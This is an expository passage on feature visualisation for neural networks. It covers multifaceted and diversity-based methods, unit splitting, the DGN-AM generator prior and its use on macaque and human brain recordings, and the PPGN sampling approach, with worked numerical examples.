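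A longer list is less likely to miss a facet of what a unit responds to. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines the 50 inputs that most strongly activate each unit. One unit in its examples responds to people in some images and to a bracket in others, and another responds to both doughnuts and carrots. A list of any fixed length can still miss a facet whose activations are weaker or whose images are rare in the collection.

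### Fixing which units are active

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to draw the different facets of a class separately. For a given image, the ReLUs produce a pattern of active and inactive units in each layer, which the team called the mask. The gradient reaches the pixels only through active units, so the mask affects the image the search produces.

The team used masks, fixed in advance, that let only some of the 6 × 6 positions in pool5 contribute. For the "terrier" class, the search produced much the same dog's head in whichever region the mask left open. For "monastery", it produced domes near the top of the image, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom, so the network had learned where these parts usually appear.

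Wei's team grouped a class's example images by their fc7 activations to separate what they called styles, then ran a search with the mask from each group. The results differed in scale, angle, colour or content. The team also tried random masks that each switched off half the units in fc6 and fc7. Two masks gave noticeably different images of the same class, but starting from two different noise images with the same mask changed the style less. The experiment covered only a few examples, but we would expect this result if noise images mostly lie in the same basin.

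The user must choose how many groups to make or how many random masks to try. A masked search also runs on a network with some connections disabled, and the full network may combine the evidence differently. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, the published results showed only two facets per class and gave no systematic way to find the others.

### Starting from an average photograph

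Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune left the network alone and changed where the search started. For a class unit, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run all of the class's roughly 1,300 training images through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 fc7 activations for each.
2. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
3. Place the images on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to put similar items close together.
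4. Divide the map into k clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres until they settle. The team used k = 10.
5. Average the pixels of the 15 images nearest each centre.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average image instead of from noise.

In the two-peak example, this means finding some real inputs near x = 2 and starting there. Averaging 15 images in step 5 worked better than averaging 1, 50, 100 or 200.

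Images for the "bell pepper" unit showed a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. Those for the "movie theater" unit showed rows of seats and the building's exterior by day and by night, and those for "bow tie" included ties on people and on cats. Colours were more natural than in earlier work, and objects were more often whole, presumably because each search targeted only one facet.

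Hidden units have no corresponding image class, so the team used the 1,000 images, out of 50,000 in the validation set, that activated each unit most strongly, cropped to the receptive field where necessary. For a conv3 unit, it clustered these images by the 384 channel responses at that unit's position. Units in conv1 and conv2 had no noticeably different facets. From conv3 onwards, the facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers they also differed in the number and kinds of object. The team selected the published examples by hand to show this variety, so they are weak evidence of how many facets a typical unit has.

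The team also made a series of blends between two photographs of ostriches from different clusters and started a search from each blend. The results showed either large ostrich heads against blue sky or distant ostriches on a grassy plain, never a combination, which is good evidence for separate basins. A similar test with a stuffed pepper and a cut-open pepper was less successful because the search produced a whole pepper from both. The team suggested that whole peppers might have a much larger basin because they are more common in the training images. Another possibility was that the network had never learned to associate stuffing with peppers.

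The user's main remaining choice is k, the number of clusters. With k set to ten, k-means divides the map into ten clusters whether the unit has two facets or thirty, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune called finding the true number an important open question. The method again depends on a collection of images, so it provides no starting point for a facet that the collection lacks.

The starting image may also leave traces in the result. Wei's team found that a network's response is not very sensitive to the overall colours of an image, so if a search starts from a reddish average image, removing the red would change the activation little. The resulting red pepper activates the unit, but its colour may contribute nothing to the activation. A facet image is also not necessarily specific to its unit. CaffeNet's top labels for two of the "grocery store" images were "custard apple" and "fig", with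 "grocery store" second.

### Rewarding images for being different

*Feature Visualization* optimises several images for the same unit at once, adding a diversity term that rewards differences between them. This approach is simpler and needs no clustering.

Comparing pixels would be a poor way to measure this difference, because shifting the same pattern a little to one side would count as a large change. *Feature Visualization* uses a measure from artistic style transfer instead. For each pair of filters i and j in a layer, it multiplies their responses at every position and adds up the products:

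Gᵢⱼ = Σ rᵢ · rⱼ

where r is a filter's response at one position. The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records which filters respond together but not where. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the images' tables, added up over all pairs of images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose a layer has two filters. In one image, filter 1 has a response of 1 at two positions and filter 2 has no response. In a second image, both filters have a response of 1 at the same single position. The tables are [2, 0; 0, 0] and [1, 1; 1, 1], and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Moving either image's pattern elsewhere in the frame would not change this number.

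With the diversity term, the search produced four different curved patterns for one GoogLeNet unit and several kinds of ball for another. *Feature Visualization* also used the term to find the cats, foxes and cars that activate a single unit, and to obtain the extra images for the fur detector.

However, the term sometimes added unrelated details, such as eyes, only because they made one image different from the rest. It also did not clearly separate the images of balls into the types a person might have wanted, such as footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

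In the two-peak example, suppose we run two searches together from slightly different starts near −0.3, and reward them for moving apart by adding w times the distance between them to their combined activation. With w = 1, they settle at −2.5 and −1.5, both near the first peak, so a weak reward can leave facets undiscovered. With w = 4.2, they end up at −4.1 and 4.1, where both activations are below −1. The second search has crossed into the second basin but gone well past its peak, so a strong reward can produce images to which the unit hardly responds.

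So the user has to choose the number of images, the measure of difference and the weight of the reward. Nguyen and colleagues ask in their survey how far apart two images should be, and by what measure, but do not answer. *Feature Visualization* also states that its authors do not understand the advantages of the different measures very well.

### Asking for a particular facet

One unit in CLIP may respond to a face, a logo and a written name, so Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualisation, a more directed method that lets the user specify the theme.

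The user first collects images of the theme, such as faces, and trains a linear probe to distinguish them from ordinary photographs. The probe is a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each activation in one of the network's earlier layers. The search then maximises

f(g(x)) + w · ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

Here g(x) is the earlier layer's activations, and f computes the target unit's activation from them, so the first term is ordinary activation maximisation. In the second term, ∇f is the rate at which the target's activation rises with each earlier activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product roughly estimates how much each earlier activation contributes to the target. The probe's weights w then favour the contributions typical of the theme.

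A simpler formula would leave out ∇f and reward anything that looked like a face, but Goh's team found that this gave much worse images. They think the gradient helps by reducing the weight of features irrelevant to the unit. Replacing the plain activations in the diversity term with the same product dramatically improved those images as well.

The themes in the study included faces, poses, text, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature, and several came from existing image collections. The method can show what a unit's response to faces looks like, but it can only draw facets that someone requests. For the cat-and-car unit, someone would already have to suspect that it responds to cars. A recognisable face is also weaker evidence that the unit responds to faces than it would be in an ordinary search, because the second term directly rewards face-like features. It would be sensible to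 check the unit's response to real photographs of faces too.

### Splitting the unit

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 divide a polysemantic unit into parts, so that an ordinary search can visualise each part. They use the fact that a unit's activation, before any ReLU, is a sum of contributions from the previous layer.

Suppose a unit adds up the responses of four earlier channels that detect fur, ears, wheels and car windows. We could replace it with two subunits, one that adds fur and ears and another that adds wheels and windows. Their sum would always equal the original activation, so the rest of the network would behave as before. But searching for images that maximise each subunit separately would favour cats for the first and cars for the second.

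*DUNE* (2026) does this with real networks. It runs unlabelled images through the network, records how much each earlier unit contributes to a strong activation, and groups activations that have similar patterns of contributions. Each group supplies the weights for one subunit, and the subunits add up exactly to the original unit. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) also replaces one channel with several, each active for only one concept. Because the new channels are part of the network, activation maximisation works on them directly.

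Such splitting should work best when the concepts depend on different earlier channels, as cats and cars probably do. It seems less promising for red and green peppers, which share most of their parts. Like Multifaceted Feature Visualization, it depends on the images used to find the groups, so it may miss a facet that those images don't show.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a score to help decide which units need splitting. The score measures how clearly a unit's strongest responses fall into distinct groups, partly by comparing the groups' meanings in CLIP. *VITAL* (2025) presents a visualisation method, with examples that show a polysemantic unit's concepts separately, next to the picture that an earlier method, MACO, produced for the same unit.

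## A generator network as the image prior

The hand-made priors of 2015 and early 2016 produced fairly natural colours and textures but seldom a whole object, and Yosinski and colleagues had suggested learning a better prior from data. Nguyen and colleagues did so in 2016 with the Deep Generator Network for Activation Maximisation (DGN-AM). DGN-AM adds a second network, the generator, which turns a short list of numbers, called the code, into an image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels.

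### Training the generator

Two of the co-authors, Dosovitskiy and Brox, originally built the generator to find out how much information about a photograph AlexNet's deeper layers retain. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), they ran ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, recorded the activations in one layer, and trained a network to rebuild each photograph from those activations alone. Each layer needed its own generator. The fc6 generator takes 4,096 numbers and produces an image 256 pixels square, which consists of 196,608 numbers.

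The generator's layout is roughly AlexNet in reverse. The code passes through three fully connected layers, and the 4,096 outputs of the last one become 256 channels on a 4 × 4 grid. Six up-convolutional layers then each double the grid's width and height, from 4 to 256. An up-convolution inserts zeros between the existing numbers and applies ordinary filters, which fill the gaps.

A code omits many details of the photograph, so several images can fit it, and training has to determine which one the generator produces. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the generator to reduce a weighted sum of three losses.

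The pixel loss is the sum of squared differences between the rebuilt image and the original. It keeps colours and large shapes in place, but on its own it produces blur. Suppose a photograph contains stripes, and the code doesn't record whether a row of pixels is 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 0, 1, 0. A generator that always outputs the first version has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. One that outputs 0.5 everywhere always has an error of 1. Training on this loss therefore favours flat grey over either set of stripes.

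The feature loss compares the two images' features in another trained network, called the comparator. For the generators in DGN-AM, this is CaffeNet up to pool5. Flat grey and stripes have very different features there, while stripes shifted slightly sideways have features similar to the original stripes, so this loss favours stripes of some kind over flat grey. It has the same weakness as activation maximisation without a prior, because many unnatural images have nearly the same features as any given photograph. When Dosovitskiy and Brox left out the adversarial loss, the rebuilt images were very noisy.

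The adversarial loss comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator and a discriminator train at the same time, against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish photographs from generated images by outputting the probability D that an image is a photograph. The generator's loss is −log D, which is 4.6 when D is 1% and 0.7 when D is 50%. Combining this loss with the pixel loss but no feature loss gave sharp images of the wrong objects, because any natural-looking picture that roughly matched the blurred one had a low loss.

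The pixel loss mattered least of the three losses. Training with only the feature and adversarial losses still worked well, but it was less stable and the images had artefacts along their borders.

Dosovitskiy and Brox expressed errors as a percentage of the average distance between two unrelated test images. With the pixel loss alone, the fc6 generator had an error of 46% in pixels and 79% in AlexNet's features. With all three losses, the errors were 55% and 48%, so the images were slightly further from the originals pixel by pixel but much closer in content. An older method, which searched over pixels with a total variation prior, had the lowest feature error, 19%. But its pixel error was 80%, and its reconstructions from the fully connected layers did not look much like photographs.

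### Searching over the code

DGN-AM freezes both the generator G and the network under study, and searches for the code

y* = arg max [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

where a is the unit's activation, ‖y‖ is the norm of the code, and λ is 0.005. This is a light penalty, since a code with a norm of 100 loses only 0.5. The search starts from a random code and repeats these steps:

1. The generator turns the code into an image.
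2. The network under study computes the unit's activation for that image.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit back to the image, and from there through the generator to the code.
4. The search moves the code a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Any number in the code that has left its permitted range returns to the nearest limit.

The gradient for the jth number in the code follows from the chain rule:

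∂a/∂yⱼ = Σᵢ (∂a/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂yⱼ)

Here ∂a/∂xᵢ is the same noisy pixel gradient as before, and ∂xᵢ/∂yⱼ is the rate at which pixel value i changes with yⱼ, a number in the code. The sum removes any part of the pixel gradient that the generator can't produce.

Suppose a generator has a single code number y and draws two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, that both have brightness y. Suppose also that the unit's activation is 3x₁ − 2x₂. A search over pixels would brighten the first and darken the second, producing the kind of fine alternation that fills unconstrained images with noise. A search over the code would follow the gradient with respect to y, which is 3 − 2 = 1, so it would raise y and brighten both pixels equally. With a step size of 0.1, one step of the pixel search raises the activation by 1.3, while one step of the code search gives a smoother image but raises the activation by only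 0.1.

Nguyen and colleagues clipped each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations of the corresponding fc6 activation, measured on ImageNet's validation images. The lower limit is zero because fc6 activations are never negative after the ReLU. The team found that clipping substantially improved the images, probably because the generator was trained only on the codes of real photographs, which left its output for very different codes unconstrained.

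But clipping limits each of the 4,096 numbers separately, so it permits combinations that no photograph would produce. Nguyen and colleagues called clipping a primitive prior and planned to learn a better one. The learned prior became the main addition in PPGN.

### Why fc6 codes give whole objects

The team tried generators for conv3, conv5, fc6 and fc7. Those for the two convolutional layers typically produced highly repeated fragments, much like those from searches over pixels, while those for the two fully connected layers produced far more coherent objects. The fc6 generator produced the best-looking images, so the team used it for everything else.

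This result differs from the one for rebuilding photographs, where convolutional codes are better. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured pixel errors of 43% from conv5, 55% from fc6 and 61% from fc7. The parts of a code taken from a real photograph already agree with one another, but activation maximisation has to make up the whole code. Each number in a convolutional code describes one patch of the image, so the search adjusts the patches separately, and no part of the code records whether the picture contains one robin or four.

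An fc6 activation depends on the entire image and can carry information about the number, size and position of objects. Changing one number in the code can therefore change distant parts of the picture together, which addresses the problem of the two half-peppers.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that longer codes are harder to search. A pool5 code has 9,216 numbers and a conv3 code has 64,896. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be right.

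### Class units and other networks

For CaffeNet's class units, the images looked clearly more like photographs than earlier results did, showing single table lamps, candles and small birds in natural colours. The team also showed 120 class images chosen at random, which is a fairer sample than a selection of the best. Many were good, though images of dogs often contained patches of fur instead of a four-legged animal.

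Sharp images could mean that the generator is reproducing its training data, a concern one reviewer raised in the published NIPS 2016 reviews of the paper. For a sample of their images, Nguyen and colleagues looked up the nearest training photograph of the same class, measured in pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and found no sign of copying.

The same generator also worked well on an AlexNet trained to classify 205 kinds of place from a different collection of photographs. It did less well on a heavily modified network that classifies human activities in video. The synthetic videos for that network's output units jumped from frame to frame, which suggested that frame order did not affect its classifications. Nguyen and colleagues then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's classification hardly changed.

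Images for GoogLeNet were weaker than those for CaffeNet, and images for the 50-layer ResNet were weaker still, although both networks were also trained on ImageNet and classified its images more accurately than CaffeNet. The generator's codes come from CaffeNet, so they may suit networks with similar features. The gradient may also become less useful after passing through many layers. Training a new generator for each network would take a lot of computation, and one of the NIPS reviewers thought this seriously limited the method's value.

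### Hidden units

In a comparison on units from all eight layers of CaffeNet, DGN-AM and Multifaceted Feature Visualization often led to the same conclusion about what a unit detects. DGN-AM produced more realistic colour and texture without starting from an average of real photographs. It rendered human and animal faces poorly, including those for some units in conv4, conv5 and fc6.

Two methods with different priors are unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance, so their agreement is some evidence that the pattern comes from the unit. The agreement also means that DGN-AM often showed little that was new. Another NIPS reviewer thought the intermediate layers looked "equally uninterpretable" with both methods, and asked what the new images added beyond a selection of strongly activating photographs.

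Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's images with human labels for the hidden units of the network in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. Each label described what the photograph regions that activated a unit had in common. Nguyen and colleagues judged that the images for the fifth-layer units matched the labels. The people who wrote the labels had not seen the synthetic images. DGN-AM did not need a collection of photographs for each unit, although its generator was trained on more than a million.

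One unit in this comparison had a label for television screens, and its synthetic images also showed people on the screens. The team took this as additional information about the unit. They may be right, but a generator trained on photographs might also add people because they often appear on screens. Showing the network real screens with and without people would help to distinguish these explanations.

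A hidden unit's position creates a complication that class units don't have. Changing the fc6 code can alter the whole picture, including areas outside the unit's receptive field. The generator alone determines what appears in those areas, so it makes sense to show only the part inside the field, as the team did. Even inside the field, the generator has learned to produce pieces of whole photographs, while the unit may respond to a texture that rarely appears alone.

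### The unit or the generator?

A more realistic image is not necessarily more informative about the unit. Suppose a class unit responds only to patches of orange and black. A generator trained on photographs may turn those patches into a complete bird, with a beak and feathers that have no effect on the activation. A viewer would overestimate what the classifier has learned. *Feature Visualization* (2017) made this argument against strong priors in general.

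Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by training three new networks with CaffeNet's design. Each had 1,000 classes of normal ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered the photographs by randomly shuffling the quarters of each image for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. They then used the original generator to visualise output units for both normal and altered classes.

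The images resembled the training data for each class. Units for shuffled classes gave cut-up objects, those for recoloured classes gave objects in the wrong colours, and those for blurred classes gave images without fine detail. Units for the normal classes in the same networks often gave coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours. The generator was the same throughout, so these differences must have come from the units.

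The test depended on the generator being able to draw such images, although it had never been trained on any. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a 2021 study of macaques that uses the same generator, explains why it can. A conventional GAN is trained to produce a realistic image from any random code. The fc6 generator was trained on codes computed from photographs, so other codes can produce shapes and combinations that resemble no particular object.

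The design also made the test easier to pass. Layout is the only difference between the normal and shuffled bird classes, so a network has to learn it to tell them apart. The original CaffeNet had no shuffled classes and could have relied much more on colour and texture. The experiment therefore shows that DGN-AM can reveal layout when a unit depends on it, but it is weaker evidence for the team's further claim that the layout in images generated for CaffeNet comes from CaffeNet.

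Evidence from networks that had learned poorly is harder to interpret. The team trained one network on only 10% of ImageNet, and it classified 20.2% of validation images correctly, against 57.4% for a network trained on all of it. The images generated for the weaker network were worse, as expected if they depend on the network under study. But they were still recognisable, which may mean that the generator compensates for some of what such a network lacks.

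### Why some images show no whole object

The patches of fur for dog classes could have been a failure of the generator. To check, Nguyen and colleagues picked five classes whose generated images had not shown the object in its standard view. From each class, they moved the photographs that did show this view, such as those of whole school buses with wheels and windows visible, into a new class. They then expanded all ten classes to about 1,300 images each by making varied copies, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

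The units for the new classes produced canonical images, including a whole bus and a standing terrier. The units for the remaining photographs still produced the same kind of partial views. Since the generator could draw a whole bus, something else must have kept one from appearing in the earlier images. The team attributed this to the training data, in which canonical views of these classes were rare.

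| Class | Share of training photographs with a canonical view | Did DGN-AM often show a canonical view? |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | No |
| Tabby cat | 3% | No |
| Irish terrier | 4% | No |
| Hartebeest | 6% | No |
| Cup | 18% | No |
| Joystick | 19% | Yes |
| Lipstick | 29% | Yes |
| Table lamp | 31% | Yes |
| Beacon | 39% | Yes |
| Brambling | 49% | Yes |

These are only ten classes, and cup and joystick differ by one percentage point. But the split-class experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation in the table, because the team changed the training data and the images changed with it.

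In an experiment meant partly as art, the team searched for images that activated two units at once and found that the second unit could bring out other views of a class. They penalised the difference between the two activations so that neither dominated. Activating "prison" and "candles" together produced the outside of a prison at night. This is an unsystematic way to find facets, and it is hard to tell what each unit contributed.

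### Recognisable images and strong responses

The altered-image and split-class experiments both used output units, for which the team knew what the training photographs looked like. If DGN-AM produces a rounded, furry shape for a hidden filter in conv4, these experiments make it plausible that some property of the shape reflects what the filter responds to, but they don't show whether it is the fur, the roundness or the colour.

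The team's choice of settings adds to this uncertainty. They tried random combinations of λ, step size and number of iterations, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They also report no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was, so a more recognisable image did not indicate a stronger response.

One NIPS reviewer, who otherwise supported the paper, asked why more recognisable images should improve our understanding of the unit if recognisability is unrelated to activation. The much less natural images of Simonyan and colleagues might even produce higher activations, since their search had fewer restrictions. The reviewer also mentioned an auditory neuron in grasshoppers whose most effective sound would be nothing like the sounds in the animal's environment. Understanding such a cell requires knowing how it responds across the range of natural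 sounds.

The objection seems right about what a single image can establish. Recognisable images are still useful in practice, because people must form a guess before they can test it, and they can't form one from noise. For example, the synthetic video prompted the experiment with shuffled frames, but the evidence came from the real video.

### The same generator and neurons in the brain

Researchers have since used the fc6 generator to study neurons in living brains, where they can record a neuron's response but cannot backpropagate through it. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm. They began with 40 codes for grey textures, showed each image to a macaque for a tenth of a second, and counted the neuron's spikes. The ten best codes went into the next generation unchanged,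 along with 30 new ones made by mixing and randomly altering the previous codes. A session lasted up to 250 generations.

In 45 of 46 experiments on the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the session, almost always increasing. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic images produced the stronger response in 24 of those. For one neuron, the synthetic images repeatedly showed a brown object with a smaller pink or brown area on top, containing dark spots. Of the 2,550 natural images tested on that neuron, the ten most effective included five of a monkey's head and torso.

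Ponce and colleagues tried the method on CaffeNet before working with monkeys. For units in the first layer, the filter itself gives the ideal image, and the evolved images resembled it. This is a useful check on the generator for hidden units, but it covers only the layer where visualisation is least needed.

In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the same approach on many more units. After 10,000 image presentations, the evolved image for CaffeNet's goldfish unit had an activation of 72.42, while the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs reached 40.55. Evolved images also typically beat the best photograph in nearly all the layers tested in five deeper networks, including versions of ResNet with 152 and 269 layers. The generator can therefore produce strong responses in networks very unlike CaffeNet, but the images are not necessarily easy to recognise.

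These figures are a partial answer to the reviewer's question about how the two kinds of image compare. The synthetic images can activate a unit far more strongly than any input it would normally receive, which is a reason not to treat them as typical inputs. Xiao and Kreiman caution that even a varied set of optimal images does not fully describe what a neuron does.

They also ran searches from ten random starts, which reached similar activations but produced different images. When they blended the codes of two such images for units in fc6 and fc8, the halfway image activated the unit less than either original. The two images may lie on separate peaks, or in a single curved region of strong responses.

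The clearest evidence of what the generator contributes comes from *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026), which ran two searches at the same time for each recording site in a macaque's visual cortex. One used the fc6 generator and the other used BigGAN, which produces photorealistic objects. At one site, the fc6 search arrived at a brown curved surface, and the BigGAN search arrived at a bird-like creature standing on grass, with a similar curve in its neck. The site responded about equally to both images.

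A researcher who had seen only the BigGAN image might have concluded that the site responded to birds. Across the experiments, pairs of images from the same site tended to share small local features, while the overall scene depended on the generator. The effect was modest, as maps of the regions that mattered had a median correlation of 0.13 for images from the same site and almost zero for images from different sites. Wang and Ponce found the same pattern in units of artificial networks, so running the search with two generators is still a practical check for hidden filters.

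Their results also show that a more realistic prior, such as BigGAN, can be less effective at raising activation. In the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple patterns such as edges, the fc6 generator raised the firing rate in all ten experiments and BigGAN in none. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, they performed about equally well, with the fc6 generator succeeding in 67 of 106 experiments and BigGAN in 65. In artificial networks, the fc6 generator reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, even the one used to classify objects.

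The fc6 generator is still in use. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) combines it with an evolutionary search to find images for a model that predicts activity in the human amygdala. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) does not use a generator. It uses functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Shinkle and Lescroart fitted a linear model to the responses of people who had watched film clips, predicting each voxel's response from the activations of Inception V3, an image classifier. This model is differentiable, so they could run ordinary gradient ascent on the image, searching over frequencies with random crops and rotations.

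Images for voxels in face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths, although no generator had been trained to produce them. Shinkle and Lescroart then showed people in the scanner images made for five brain regions. In each of the first two participants, four regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those for the other regions, but the difference was significant in only three regions for one participant and one region for the other. When the researchers made images from the average of four people's models and showed them to four other people, the difference was significant in three of the five regions.

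## How PPGN samples many images instead of finding one maximum

DGN-AM usually produces a whole object, but its images for any one unit tend to look much the same. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate this with ImageNet's "cardoon" class, a thistle-like plant. Searches from different random codes kept producing a close-up of the plant against a green background, with small variations such as two or three flowers instead of one. These images closely resembled the nine photographs that activate the unit most strongly, while photographs picked at random from the class were far more varied.

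Activation maximisation looks for the single best input, whereas PPGN gives every image a probability and is designed to keep moving among the probable ones. Nguyen and colleagues released PPGN in December 2016 and presented it at the CVPR conference in 2017.

### A probability for every image

Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and let p(y|x) be the probability of label y according to the network under study when its input is x. For an output class, the softmax already supplies p(y|x). The joint probability of an image and a label is

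p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Only a natural-looking image of the right object makes both factors, p(x) and p(y|x), large. Random noise has a tiny p(x), and a good photograph of the wrong object has a tiny p(y|x). The condition network supplies p(y|x). The method is called "plug and play" because a researcher can replace this network without retraining whatever supplies p(x).

Now fix the label at one class, c. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images for that class:

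p(x|c) = p(x) · p(c|x) / p(c)

The denominator p(c) is the same for every image. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the constant:

∇log p(x|c) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(c|x)

Here ∇log p(x) points towards images that look more like photographs, whatever their subject, and ∇log p(c|x) points towards images that the condition network assigns more confidently to class c. Their sum resembles the gradient of a(x) − R(x) from the hand-made priors, with log p(x) in place of the penalty. A search that only followed this gradient would still stop at a single maximum.

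### Langevin sampling

A common way to sample from a distribution is to take a random walk through it. In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, each step proposes a small random move and compares the probability of the new point with that of the old one. If the new point is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is less probable, the walk moves there with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. For example, under a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the point 1.5 is 37% as probable as the point 0.5. When a step proposes a move from 0.5 to 1.5, the walk therefore moves 37% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. Over a long walk, the share of steps spent in each region approaches the region's probability.

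Such a walk is slow because its moves are small and have no preferred direction. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) adds a push along the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (σ²/2) · ∇log p(xₜ) + N(0, σ²)

where N(0, σ²) is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². For an image, each pixel value gets its own. MALA then accepts or rejects the move, using a slightly more complicated ratio. The gradient pulls the walk towards a peak and the noise scatters it. The two balance at the correct spread because the weight on the gradient is half the variance of the noise.

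PPGN omits the accept-or-reject step because the ratio requires the value of p(x), which nobody can compute for a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues call the shortened algorithm MALA-approx. The omission introduces little error when the steps are small. For the bell curve above with σ² = 0.2, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and adds noise, so the variance of the points settles at 0.2 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.05 instead of the correct value of 1.

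Statisticians call such a walk a chain, and say it mixes well if it soon moves from one kind of image to another. In the earlier two-peak example, a well-mixed chain would spend about 38% of its steps in the basin that repeated gradient ascent almost always missed.

### Three adjustable weights

Nguyen and colleagues found that the method worked better when each term had its own weight:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(c|xₜ)/∂xₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

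ε₁ weights the prior, ε₂ weights the condition, and ε₃ is the standard deviation of the noise. MALA would require ε₁ = ε₂ = ε₃²/2. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues swap the first two symbols, using ε₁ for the condition and ε₂ for the prior.

Suppose x is a single number, currently 0.5. Let the prior be the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, let p(c|x) = 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), and set ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.1. One step then consists of three changes:

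- The gradient of the log prior is −x = −0.5, which contributes −0.05.
- The class probability is 0.731. The gradient of its logarithm is 2 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.538, which contributes about 0.054.
- The random draw happens to be 0.05.

The new value is 0.5 − 0.05 + 0.054 + 0.05 ≈ 0.554. Without noise, the prior and the condition would balance at about 0.52, and every run would end there. The distribution has a mean of about 0.61 and a standard deviation of about 0.80, so a correct sampler would often produce values below 0 or above 1.

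Earlier methods correspond to particular settings of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃). The setting (0, 1, 0) has no prior and no noise, and on a large network it produces fooling images. It is equivalent to assuming that all images are equally probable, because the gradient of a constant is zero. The setting (λ, 1, 0) with a bell-curve prior centred on zero gives L2 decay:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)xₜ + ∂log p(c|xₜ)/∂xₜ

DGN-AM applies the same rule to a code instead of pixels. Methods that use blur, jitter or the other operators replace (1 − λ)xₜ with r(xₜ). None of these methods adds noise at each step, so each method's results can vary only with the starting point.

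### Which class gradient to follow

The match with earlier methods is not exact, because most of them maximised the logit, the raw class score, and the sampler calls for the logarithm of the probability. Write l for a logit and s for the corresponding softmax probability. The three possible gradients are:

| Quantity to raise | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Logit of class c | ∂l_c/∂x |
| Probability of class c | s_c · (∂l_c/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂lⱼ/∂x) |
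| Logarithm of the probability | ∂l_c/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂lⱼ/∂x |

The gradient of the probability s_c equals the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by s_c. If all 1,000 classes start out equally probable, s_c is 0.001, so the gradient of the probability is a thousand times smaller than that of the logarithm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this small factor, rather than the influence of the other classes, may explain why Simonyan's team and others got poor images by maximising the probability. They used the logarithm in all their PPGN experiments and recommend it for activation maximisation generally.

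Maximising the logarithm of the probability also favours features that separate the class from similar ones. Raising the logit for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too. Suppose curved horns would raise both logits by 3, while a long face would raise only the hartebeest's, by 2. A search on the logit would favour the horns because they raise it more. But if the network divides its probability equally between the two animals, the horns leave the hartebeest's probability unchanged because they raise both logits by the same amount. The face increases that probability, so a search on its logarithm would favour the face.

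Which behaviour is better depends on what the researcher wants to know. The hartebeest unit does respond to horns, and an image without them would not show this. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the selective version because it contains only what is special to the unit.

For a hidden filter, PPGN applies a softmax across all the layer's channels at one position and treats the filter's share as p(c|x). This share measures how far the filter's response exceeds those of the other filters at that position. It has the form of a probability, but the network doesn't normally compute it and no training has calibrated it.

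### A gradient from a denoising autoencoder

The sampler needs the gradient of log p(x) but never log p(x) itself. A denoising autoencoder R, trained to remove noise with variance σ² from its input, can estimate this gradient:

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The numerator is the correction that the autoencoder makes to its input. To see why this correction points towards more probable inputs, take clean values from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and add noise. Suppose the noisy value is 0.5. The noise could have pushed it up from a lower value or down from a higher one, but values nearer zero are more common, so the best guess is slightly below 0.5. The exact best guess is x/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.1, this is 0.49505, and the formula gives

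(0.49505 − 0.5) / 0.01 = −0.495

The true gradient at 0.5 is −0.5.

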